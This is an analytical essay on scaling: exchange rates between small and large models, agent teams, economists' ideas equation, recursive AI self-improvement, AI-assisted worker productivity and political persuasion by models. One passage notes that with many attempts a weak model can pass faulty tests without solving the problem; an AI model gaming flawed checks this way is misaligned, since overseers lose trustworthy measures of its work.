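Some tasks let us compare separate attempts directly, because a computer can test each answer. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker can verify every line of a formal proof. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a small model solves a problem 10 percent of the time and a large one solves it 30 percent of the time, one attempt by the large model is worth about 3.4 attempts by the small one. For that problem, the ratio is the same for any number of attempts.

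In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to models that are now several generations old. They generated up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. When they plotted coverage against the logarithm of attempts, the curves for models of the same family on the same task had much the same shape but were shifted horizontally. A fixed horizontal distance on a logarithmic axis is a fixed ratio of attempts, so this is evidence that, on a given task, a smaller model needs a roughly constant multiple of a larger model's attempts to reach the same coverage.

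The rate, k, could be surprisingly low. Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute to run each. The smaller model always had higher coverage on two sets of mathematics problems and one of formal proofs. An attempt by the larger model uses about nine times as much compute, so it must have been worth fewer than about nine attempts by the smaller one. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters takes slightly more than three doublings, so k was below 2 on these problems. On competitive programming problems, the larger model was nearly always the better use of compute, so k was generally above 2. Neither comparison includes the compute used for training.

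Repeated attempts also saved money on real software problems. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. With five attempts, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6 percent for a total of $10.80, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24 percent with one attempt for $39.

The tests could be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. In the competitive programming set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. With hundreds of attempts, a weak model may find an answer that passes a faulty test without solving the problem.

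A perfect checker can't help if a model never produces the right answer. The Pythia models, even the one with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had seen too little code in training. If so, the limit came from their training data rather than their size.

### When nobody can check the answers

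Without a checker, a correct answer is useful only if there is some other way to pick it out. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and a reward model, a separate network that scores each answer. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model went from 100 to 10,000 attempts at competition mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent, but the success rate of the best selection method rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

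Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, extra votes make the group more likely to choose the wrong one. The results suggest that no number of these small models, choosing answers by vote, could match a larger model that succeeds on 60 percent of first attempts. In that case k has no finite value, even though the small models eventually produce the right answer to nearly every problem.

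The ease of checking answers makes a similar difference in Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates. For programming problems with unlimited free checks, they estimated that a millionfold increase in running compute could make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute, though this extrapolated far beyond the data. When a system could submit only ten of its answers, extra running compute could make up for at most about a tenfold cut. Better checkers might close some of this gap. Brown and colleagues read 105 lines of reasoning that had led to correct answers on school mathematics problems and judged more than 90 percent of them sound, so there was usually sound reasoning for a good checker to recognise.

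Factual recall has a harder limit, because copies of a small model all lack the same facts. A larger model that stored one of those facts is worth more for recalling it than any number of copies. A search engine could supply the fact, but the knowledge would then come from outside the models.

### Do models work well in teams?

The critic meant models that work together, not just models that make separate attempts. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 experiments, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a coordinator, some discussed the problem as equals, some combined the two, and some worked separately until a final step joined their results. Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent.

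| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team, depending on its type |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 57% to 81% higher |
| Web research | 32% | 35% lower to 9% higher |
| Office tasks | 63% | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 39% to 70% lower |

The changes are relative, so the best team raised the success rate in financial analysis from 35 to 63 percent. In that task, different agents could look into regulation, news and company filings at the same time. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used much of its budget on messages.

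Kim and colleagues estimated that using a team starts to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, because there is less left to gain and the overhead of coordination stays the same. Their statistical model accounts for only 37 percent of the variation in results on data it was not fitted to, so the threshold is approximate. The experiments held the budget fixed, so they show whether dividing a given amount of work among agents improves results, but they don't measure how much more a team achieves when its budget grows with its membership.

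Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, let the budget grow as they added copies of a model. Between one and eight copies took turns commenting on a question for three rounds, and the first copy then wrote the answer. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy often rose and then fell as copies were added. On abstract algebra, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 61 percent with two copies, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight, even when the researchers padded the conversations to equal length. Each subject had only 17 questions, which the copies answered three times, so the rise from two to four copies amounts to only six more correct answers out of 51.

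Teams of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, by contrast, generally got worse as copies were added. Each copy also read everything the others had written, so the number of tokens grew with the square of the team's size. A formula such as n^s cannot describe a team whose output rises and then falls as it grows, whatever the value of s. When models work together in this way, there may be no team of smaller models that can match a larger one, although Li and colleagues only tested teams of up to eight.

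Comparing a large model with identical copies of a small one may underestimate what a team of small models can do. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that a team's performance depends on its number of independent lines of reasoning, which they call effective channels. If each channel removed a fifth of the remaining uncertainty, ten channels would leave about 11 percent of the original uncertainty. Ten copies that reason in nearly the same way amount to little more than one channel and would leave almost 80 percent.

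In their experiments, two agents with different models, instructions or tools could match or beat sixteen identical ones. Giving the agents different personas had a smaller effect. When agents voted on school mathematics problems, going from 2 to 16 agents raised accuracy from 86.5 to 89.7 percent with identical personas, and from 87.3 to 92.1 percent with varied ones. On another benchmark, two agents with varied personas did worse than sixteen with identical ones. A varied group of small models might therefore replace a large one at a lower k than identical copies could, but k would depend on which agents are in the group as well as on N.

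### What is k for research?

None of these experiments measures k for scientific research, which was the critic's example. Research combines tasks with very different exchange rates. A computer can test whether a program runs, but it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking. Some tasks divide easily among many agents, while others depend on one agent remembering how hundreds of earlier steps fit together.

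To measure k directly, researchers would have to train two models the same way, one with twice the parameters of the other, and give groups of each the same open problems. They would then look for the group sizes at which independent judges rate the results equally good. They would have to repeat the comparison with larger groups, because a result for ten agents might not hold for a million. The experiment would be expensive, and the judges might disagree about what counts as equally good research.

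Even with a reliable estimate of k, we would not know how fast research output grows with model size, because that also depends on s. If k were 8, doubling the size of every model would multiply output by 8 if s is 1, by 2.8 if s is 1/2, and by 1.7 if s is 1/4. The best evidence on s for research comes from human scientists and inventors.

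## Does scientific output grow as a square root or a logarithm of the number of researchers?

Barak's critic guessed that most economists would expect scientific output to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers than like its logarithm. In economists' standard equation for the growth of ideas, one exponent determines how much output increases when more researchers work at once, just as s did for copies of a model.

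### The ideas equation

The usual form of the equation goes back to Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. (He is an economist, and not the Jones who ran the Hex experiments.) It is

technology added per year = δ × n^λ × A^φ

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and machinery. n is the number of researchers, which economists usually write as L, for labour. The constant δ only sets the units.

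The exponent λ is the research elasticity. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the technology they add in a year. If researchers duplicate one another's work, as when several firms race for the same patent, λ is below 1. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes". If λ is 1/2, the technology added each year grows as the square root of the number of researchers.

The exponent φ describes the effect of past discoveries. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if earlier researchers have taken the easy ideas. If φ were 0, a physicist would make new discoveries as easily today as a hundred years ago.

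Many earlier growth models set both exponents to 1. Dividing the equation by A then gives a growth rate of δ × n, so a country that doubled its number of researchers would double its growth rate for good. Jones argued that the history of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. In his version φ is below 1, and the growth rate is

δ × n^λ / A^(1−φ)

As A rises, the denominator grows and progress slows down unless n rises too. The growth rate stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which happens when

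growth rate of A = λ/(1 − φ) × growth rate of n

For example, if λ is 1/2 and φ is 0, a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year makes technology grow by 2 percent a year.

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is called the return to research, and it can differ a great deal from λ. If λ and φ are both 1/2, the return is 1. A permanent doubling of the number of researchers then raises the flow of new technology by only 41 percent at first, but the new ideas help researchers find later ones, so technology eventually reaches twice the level it would otherwise have had. A square-root rule could therefore hold for this year's discoveries but not for the long-run level of technology.

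### How large is λ?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, wrote that there is "no consensus" on the right value. They used 1 as their benchmark and checked their main results with 3/4. They also cited Michael Kremer (1993), who considers values above 1, which could occur if researchers in a larger network help one another more.

They chose a λ of 1 partly because of how they counted researchers. They divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so a less talented researcher on a lower salary counts as less than one person. This count already allows for a shortage of talent as a field expands, but a headcount doesn't, so the same field could have a lower λ per head than per unit of spending. They also suspected that λ is lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one. A government that doubled cancer research within a year would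 probably pay for much duplicated or second-rate work, but the same growth over 20 years would leave time to train people and open new lines of research.

The published estimates are much lower, averaging about 0.2 across the many studies combined by Sequeira and Neves (2020) in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. They also found some evidence of publication bias, which arises when journals favour certain results. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labour, and lower in studies of rich countries alone. A separate review of research on European regions found that 1 percent more local research spending went with about 0.5 percent more patents, which would be a square-root relationship if patents were a good measure of ideas.

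| λ | Effect of doubling the researchers | Effect of 100 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (average of published estimates) | × 1.15 | × 2.5 |
| 0.5 (the critic's guess) | × 1.41 | × 10 |
| 0.75 (Bloom and colleagues' check) | × 1.68 | × 32 |
| 1 (their benchmark) | × 2 | × 100 |

The critic's claim about "most economists" is therefore too strong for the square root itself. The critic cited no survey, and one half is only a reasonable value in the middle of a wide range. The claim is fairer for power laws in general, because economists routinely write the equation with a power of n, but that is mostly a convention. A study that assumes a power law and estimates its exponent hasn't tested the power law against a logarithm, and the two are hard to tell apart when the exponent is small. Over a hundredfold increase in researchers, a logarithmic curve through the same endpoints differs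 from a power of 0.2 by at most about 11 percent, and measurements of "ideas" are seldom accurate enough to detect that difference.

There may also be no single value of λ. Suppose that a field has 1,000 equally promising questions and each researcher picks one without knowing the others' choices. On average, 100 researchers cover 95 different questions and 200 cover 181, so doubling their number nearly doubles the output. But 1,000 researchers cover 632 questions and 2,000 cover 865, which is 1.37 times as many and close to the 1.41 that a square root would give. In this example, λ falls as the field gets more crowded. It also depends on organisation, since a coordinator who gave each researcher a different question could keep λ at 1 until every question was taken.

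### Twice the years or four times the people

The critic proposed measuring the returns to people in the same way as the exchange rate between small and large models, by asking how many times larger a group would have to be to achieve in a given time what a smaller group achieves in twice that time. The critic again estimated about 4, but warned that this is even harder to measure for people than for models.

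Suppose that output is n^λ × T, where T is the number of years worked. The larger group matches the longer-lasting one when its size is multiplied by m, with

(m × n)^λ × T = n^λ × 2T

and therefore

m = 2^(1/λ)

With λ at 1/2, m is 4, so 100 people working for 20 years do as much as 400 people working for 10. Doing the same work in 10 years would take 3,200 people if λ were 0.2, the average published estimate, and 200 if λ were 1.

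The result doesn't require progress to be steady. For a constant number of researchers, the ideas equation gives a level of technology that depends on n and T only through n^λ × T, whatever the value of φ. Past ideas may speed up or slow down the work, but they do so equally for both groups. The critic's figure of 4 is therefore another way of stating the square root. The two guesses are consistent, but the second adds no evidence for the first.

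If output were instead log n × T, squaring the number of people would increase output only as much as doubling the years. A group of 100 would have to grow to 10,000 to finish in half the time, and a group of a million would have to grow to a trillion. In very large communities, extra people would add almost nothing to output, which is hard to believe in a world with thousands of separate fields.

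### When only the best idea counts

A logarithm is more plausible within a single narrow problem, where the best solution replaces the others. Farmers plant the best variety of wheat they can get, and the second-best variety adds little. Suppose each attempt produces an idea of random quality, independent of the rest. The output of n attempts is then the quality of the best idea.

The best of n ideas is typically about as good as the level that one idea in n exceeds. How fast this level rises with n depends on how quickly very good ideas become rare (the tail of the distribution).

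In an exponential tail, each further step up in quality makes ideas rarer by the same factor. The chance that an idea is better than x is e^(−x/b), where b sets the size of a step. Setting n × e^(−x/b) equal to 1 gives

best quality ≈ b × ln n

In a Pareto tail, each doubling of quality makes ideas rarer by the same factor. The chance of beating x is x^(−a), and setting n × x^(−a) equal to 1 gives

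best quality ≈ n^(1/a)

This is a square root when a is 2. The table compares 100 researchers with 10,000, assuming each has one idea and b is 1.

| Tail | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.6 | 9.2 | × 2 |
| Pareto, a = 5 | 2.5 | 6.3 | × 2.5 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 10 | 100 | × 10 |
| Pareto, a = 1 | 100 | 10,000 | × 100 |

The extra 9,900 researchers only double the quality of the best idea if the tail is exponential, but they raise it tenfold if the tail is Pareto with a = 2. The random search for delivery routes matched the exponential row because its success was measured in bits.

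As with Elo points and odds, the shape depends on the unit. If a plant breeder's yields have a Pareto tail when measured in tonnes, they will have an exponential tail when measured in doublings.

In 1997, the economist Samuel Kortum built a theory of growth on this kind of search. In his model, researchers draw new techniques at random and patent the ones that beat the existing best. He gave the distribution of techniques a Pareto tail because productivity then grows steadily as long as the total number of attempts grows steadily.

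When the square root arises in this way, only the total number of attempts matters, so doubling the years has exactly the same effect as doubling the people. In the ideas equation, this corresponds to λ = 1 and φ = 1 − a. If a = 2, then φ = −1 and the return to research is 1/2. The researchers don't duplicate one another's work at all, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. The critic's figure of 4 for the trade between years and people requires the square root to come from crowding instead.

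Jones later asked what happens if new ideas are combinations of old ones. With 10 ingredients, there are about a thousand ways to choose which to include, and with 20 there are about a million. If someone can test every combination, doubling the number of ingredients doubles the logarithm of the number tested, so even with an exponential tail, the quality of the best idea grows in direct proportion to the number of ingredients. But Jones passes on a story that the economist George Akerlof replied to a calculation of this kind by asking how many of the combinations were "like chicken ice cream". Bad combinations can't lower the quality of the best one, but researchers still have to spend time ruling them out.

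### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in several fields, defining it as the yearly growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. If φ and λ were both 1, this ratio would stay constant, and a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing exponentially.

Their clearest example is the computer chip. Since 1971, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35 percent a year. To measure research effort, they added up the chip research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned chips. By 2014, research effort was 18 times its 1971 level. Since the growth rate had not changed, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18.

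The fall ranges from a factor of 8 to a factor of 26, depending on how broadly spending is defined. Counting only Intel's spending gives a factor of 347, but Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so its expansion is a poor measure of growth in chip research as a whole.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% |
| Crop yields (corn, soybeans, cotton, wheat) | about 5% |
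| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| US firms listed on stock markets, on average | about 10% |
| US economy as a whole, since the 1930s | 5.1% |

The evidence from firms is the least reliable, because the data are poorer and the firms differ widely, although research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of them. The figure for the whole economy suggests that opening new, easier fields did not make up for research getting harder within existing ones. US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while the economy's productivity growth fell by nearly half. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, points to a 2020 follow-up that found a similar result outside the United States.

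Duplicated effort can explain only part of the decline. If λ is 1/2, 18 times as many researchers should produce 4.2 times as many new ideas about chips, and even if λ is 0.2, they should produce 1.8 times as many. The growth rate did not rise, so later advances must also have been harder. But we cannot separate the two causes exactly with this data, because a lower λ leaves less of the decline for φ to explain.

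The published version of 2020 kept the finding that chips need more than 18 times as many researchers. But Bloom and colleagues counted an idea as a proportional improvement, one that raises technology by a certain percentage, and they admitted that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Counting transistors instead of percentages would have reversed the conclusion. Twenty-one and a half doublings multiplied both the number of transistors on a chip and the number added each year by about 3 million. With 18 times the research effort, each researcher in 2014 was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971.

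### Counting in doublings

The critic used semiconductors to argue that progress often looks logarithmic only because of how people count it. At the growth rates Bloom and colleagues measured, each doubling of transistor density took about 14 percent more research than the one before, so the number of doublings grows with the logarithm of research effort. But someone who buys a chip gets transistors, and their number has grown much faster than research effort.

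Dividing the growth rate of density by the growth rate of research effort gives a return to research of about 5. If both trends continued, total effort and density would rise as follows.

| Total research effort | Doublings of density | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 35 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,250 |
| 8 | 15 | 44,000 |

The middle column follows a logarithm, and the last column follows a power law with an exponent of 5. That power law is far steeper than a square root or even a straight line. It also agrees with a commenter's estimate elsewhere in the LessWrong thread that doubling semiconductor research cuts costs about 30-fold.

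The exponent doesn't prove what more funding would achieve. As with compute and time horizons, two steady trends would fit a power law even if neither caused the other. Advances in other sciences also helped chip makers, but the calculation attributes all the progress to semiconductor research.

Returns to research are also unusually high for chips. In the US economy as a whole, research effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year. If productivity had grown by 2 percent a year, the return to research would be 0.47, and at 1 percent it would be 0.23. The critic's square root, an exponent of 0.5, is a reasonable guess for the whole economy but far too low for transistors. Other technologies "grow less explosively quickly", as the critic put it, so the exponent has to be estimated separately for each field.

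### Price's square root and Rescher's logarithm

Two older claims about science also involve a square root and a logarithm, but they concern different questions. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that if a field has N authors, √N of them write half its papers. In a field of 100 authors, 10 would write half the papers, and in a field of 10,000, 100 would.

This square root describes how concentrated the work is, and total output can still grow in any way at all. Suppose that authors write 10 papers each on average, however large the field. The 100 authors then write 1,000 papers, and the most productive 10 write 500 of them. The 10,000 authors write 100,000 papers, and the most productive 100 write 50,000. Output has grown in full proportion to the number of authors, and Price's law holds in both fields. (It also implies that the leading authors of the larger field write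 500 papers each instead of 50, which is a reason to doubt it for large fields.)

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher held that the number of routine findings grows in proportion to scientific effort, but the number of first-rate findings grows only with the logarithm of that effort. Whether a community's output grows linearly or logarithmically could therefore depend on how good a result has to be before we count it.

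The random search for ideas gives one way this could happen, although it isn't Rescher's own argument. Count an idea as first-rate if it beats every earlier idea on the same problem. The first idea always does so, the second has a chance of 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The expected number of such records among n ideas is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

This comes to 5.2 records in 100 ideas and 9.8 in 10,000. The result holds for any distribution of quality, as long as the ideas are independent and no two are equally good. It also fits the observation that led Kortum to his model, which was that patenting in the United States stayed roughly level for decades while the number of researchers rose steeply. If the total number of ideas grows exponentially, its logarithm grows by the same amount each year, and so does the number of records.

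The number of breakthroughs can grow logarithmically with effort even if the value of science does not. If the quality of techniques has a Pareto tail, each breakthrough improves on the previous best by a similar percentage on average. The number of breakthroughs then grows with the logarithm of effort, while the quality of the best technique grows as a power of effort.

### When AI does the research

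The ideas equation matters for AI because AI systems increasingly help develop their successors. Better algorithms make models more capable, and those models can then help find even better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends partly on λ and φ.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. In the simplest case, research effort rises in proportion to A. The flow of new ideas then grows as A to the power λ + φ, and progress accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1. This condition is equivalent to the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), being greater than 1.

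Averages from other fields fall close to the border. Neves and Sequeira's *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (2018) found that published estimates of φ average slightly less than 1. If φ is 0.8 and λ is 0.2, its average, the return to research is exactly 1. But the return is very sensitive to φ. It is 0.67 when φ is 0.7 and 2 when φ is 0.9. The averages also come from different sets of studies, mostly of patents and national economies.

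Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate for AI itself. They defined a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. In their model, this acceleration happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research, the gain in capability from better algorithms, and the gain in research effort from more capable AI.

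They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been tripling every year. For capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop keeps going only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which means each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when evidence that AI sped up engineers at all was inconclusive. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Taken at face value, their estimate implies a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. One doubling of efficiency would then lead to about 0.56 of a further doubling, which would lead to 0.32 of another, and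 the loop would die out.

Even the 9 percent is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' estimate very likely exaggerated and because research requires more than labour. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, as an earlier estimate of the cost of training models suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only about 3 percent per point.

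The return to research is uncertain in the other direction too. The table uses the range of estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected and assumes, as they do, that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| × 2.5 (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
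| × 3 (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| × 3.5 | 1.1 | 14% |
| × 10 | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a 9 percent gain would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. The gain per point has probably also been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

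Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the missing number from the trade-off between better models and more copies. Older estimates of that trade-off, based on the work of Villalobos and Atkinson, imply that one index point is equivalent to roughly 16 to 35 percent more copies. The model weights this gain by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. At 35 percent, that share would have to exceed about half for the loop to sustain itself, while at 16 percent even a share of 100 percent would fall just short. No developer has published its share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

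Several bottlenecks could weaken the loop later. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu could not establish in a 2025 study how far extra labour can replace compute. Some algorithms work well only in very large training runs, so a developer would have to buy more chips to benefit from them. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two processes use equal amounts of compute and AI makes one a hundred times more efficient, total compute use falls by slightly less than half.

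### Do copies step on one another's toes?

Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one measure of research effort. This lets them use the record of human research to predict what AI research will do, but they have to assume that copies of a model add to progress in the same way as people.

Copies of a model may duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. People differ in training, taste and stubbornness, so they try different things, whereas copies start from the same knowledge and tend to favour the same ideas. This may be why two varied agents could match sixteen identical ones in the experiments on teams. If 10,000 copies had only 100 distinct ideas, n in the best-of-n calculation would be 100 instead of 10,000. That would reduce output by nine tenths with a Pareto tail and a = 2, but only by half with an exponential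 tail.

On the other hand, human researchers duplicate some work because of rivalry and secrecy, and copies of an AI run by one developer would have no reason to compete for patents. They could share the results of every failed experiment immediately, and a coordinator could give each copy a different question, which would eliminate duplication in the example of the 1,000 questions. Rival developers would still repeat one another's work.

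The difference would matter most after a sudden expansion. A field with λ at 0.2 and φ at 0.8 has the same return to research as one with λ at 1 and φ at 0. But if the number of researchers suddenly rises 100-fold, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast in the first field and 100 times as fast in the second. A developer that can start a million copies of an AI system in an afternoon could cause such an expansion, and estimates based on the gradual growth of human research are of little use for predicting its effect.

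Direct evidence is scarce. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and each 1 percent gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work. That implies about 5,600 hours of work, and contributors said most of it went into ideas that failed. METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on an already highly optimised version, and AI agents have so far made only small contributions. The test compared models working alone, so it can't be used to estimate λ for copies.

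Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company would give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI labour. If teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of an AI worked on the same problem with enough compute for their experiments, the growth in results with team size would show how much the copies duplicate one another's work.

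## How do effects on people and on work grow with model size?

Some studies measure how model size affects outcomes that matter to people directly, unlike test scores, which matter only if they predict something else. To study how much a better model adds to professional work, Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, randomly assigned workers models of different sizes, or none, and recorded how long they took, how good their work was and how much they earned. Other researchers have measured how far models of different sizes shift people's political opinions.

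### Translators

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali recruited 300 professional translators who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text alone and then five more, either alone or with one of 13 models. Everyone who finished earned $10, plus $2 for each translation that three experienced professionals gave an average grade of at least 6 out of 7.

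Access to any model cut the average time per task by 31 percent, from 601 to 414 seconds. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, but this difference could be due to chance, partly because the group without AI did only about 100 of the 1,500 tasks.

Among translators who had a model, each tenfold increase in the model's training compute saved another 51 seconds, or 12.3 percent of their average time. It also raised their grades by 0.25 points and their earnings by $0.19 a minute, or 16 percent. Most of the time saved came from having AI at all, which saved 187 seconds. Saving that much through added compute would take nearly four tenfold increases, and the 13 models spanned only a little more than two.

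Slower translators gained more from better models. Merali split the translators by how long they took on the first text, which they all translated alone. A tenfold increase in compute cut the slower half's time by 21.1 percent and the faster half's by 4.9 percent. The 4.9 percent figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so a highly skilled translator may gain little from a larger model.

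The range of models is too narrow to show whether translation time follows a logarithm, which would save the same number of seconds with each tenfold increase, or a power law, which would save the same percentage of the remaining time. If the first tenfold increase saves 12.3 percent, a hundredfold increase would save 24.6 percent under the logarithm and 23.1 percent under the power law, a difference of about six seconds on a seven-minute task.

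### Consultants, analysts and managers

In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran a similar experiment on longer tasks. Merali assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included analysing a marketing test and revising a financial report. Acceptable work earned $15, and a grade of at least 5 out of 7 doubled the payment.

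Merali reports that having AI raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, from $0.69 to $1.24, and total earnings, including bonuses, by 146 percent. Both percentages look too high. The $0.69 is the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task, so it appears to apply to one reference task rather than the whole control group. In the unadjusted data, people without AI averaged $0.98 a minute and people with AI averaged $1.47, a gain of 50 percent. Total earnings were 71 percent higher in the same comparison.

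Even the 50 percent overstates how much faster the typical person worked. Average time fell by only about 100 seconds out of 1,600, and that drop could be due to chance. Earnings per minute can rise much more than average time falls, because a few people who finish very quickly earn very high rates and raise the average.

The paper's best-known result is that each year of progress in models cut the time per task by 8 percent. To calculate this, Merali treated people with no AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. These people made up about a third of the sample, so the 8 percent figure combines the benefit of having AI with the benefit of having a newer model. An office that already uses AI therefore can't use it to estimate how much it would gain by upgrading.

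The comparison by compute avoids this problem because it includes only people who had a model. Among them, a tenfold increase in compute cut time by 5.9 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 16 percent reduction to a 6 percent increase. Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly gain to compute and 44 percent to better methods. This split is doubtful because the two slopes come from different groups of people. The compute slope probably also includes some of the benefit of better methods, as in the pooled data of Ho and colleagues.

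| Outcome | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time, any AI compared with none | 31% less | 6% less (could be chance) |
| Time, per tenfold increase in compute | 12% less | 6% less (could be chance) |
| Grade out of 7, any AI compared with none | +0.2 (could be chance) | +0.6 |
| Grade out of 7, per tenfold increase in compute | +0.25 | no clear change |
| Total earnings per minute, per tenfold increase in compute | +16% | about +10% (could be chance) |

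These gains are much smaller than the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete alone. By the earlier estimate, ten times more compute makes a model's time horizon about four times as long, but it made translators only about 14 percent faster. One likely reason is that people still have to read the source, write instructions and check the result, and a larger model doesn't make them read faster.

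### When people make the model's work worse

On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had graders mark what the models produced alone. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.52. People with AI averaged 4.34, and their grades did not rise with the model's compute. On average, then, people using the best models handed in worse work than those models produced alone.

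Merali concludes that people cap the quality of the work, improving a weak model's drafts and worsening a strong model's, but the data support a weaker conclusion. For people working with AI, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in quality per tenfold increase in compute runs from a loss of 0.33 points to a gain of 0.27. That rules out the 0.51 points that the models gained on their own, so people did lose some of the improvement. But the interval includes the 0.25 points that translators gained, so quality may still have risen somewhat.

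Having AI helped much less on multi-step tasks, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, than on analytical ones. It raised total earnings by $0.34 a minute on multi-step tasks, which could be due to chance, and by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks. It is unclear whether *better* models also help less with multi-step work. The time workers took seemed to fall by 4.8 percent a year on multi-step tasks and 10.7 percent on analytical ones, but when Merali adjusted for the workers' backgrounds and abilities, the figures were about 9.6 and 10.5 percent.

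The models in this experiment could only exchange text with the worker, who had to operate the spreadsheet or email program. AI agents that use such programs themselves could make a much larger difference to multi-step work, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

### Single political messages

Persuasion offers a more direct test of Barak's rule because researchers have measured it across a much wider range of model sizes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 messages about ten American policy issues. The models ranged from 70 million parameters to an assumed 300 billion for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers had not published their sizes. The team then asked 25,982 American adults for their views on an issue, after showing some of them a message of 150 to 250 words. The persuasive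 effect is the difference in average agreement, on a 0 to 100 scale, between people who read a message and people who didn't.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points, so persuasiveness grew roughly with the logarithm of model size. But a model with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those human researchers wrote.

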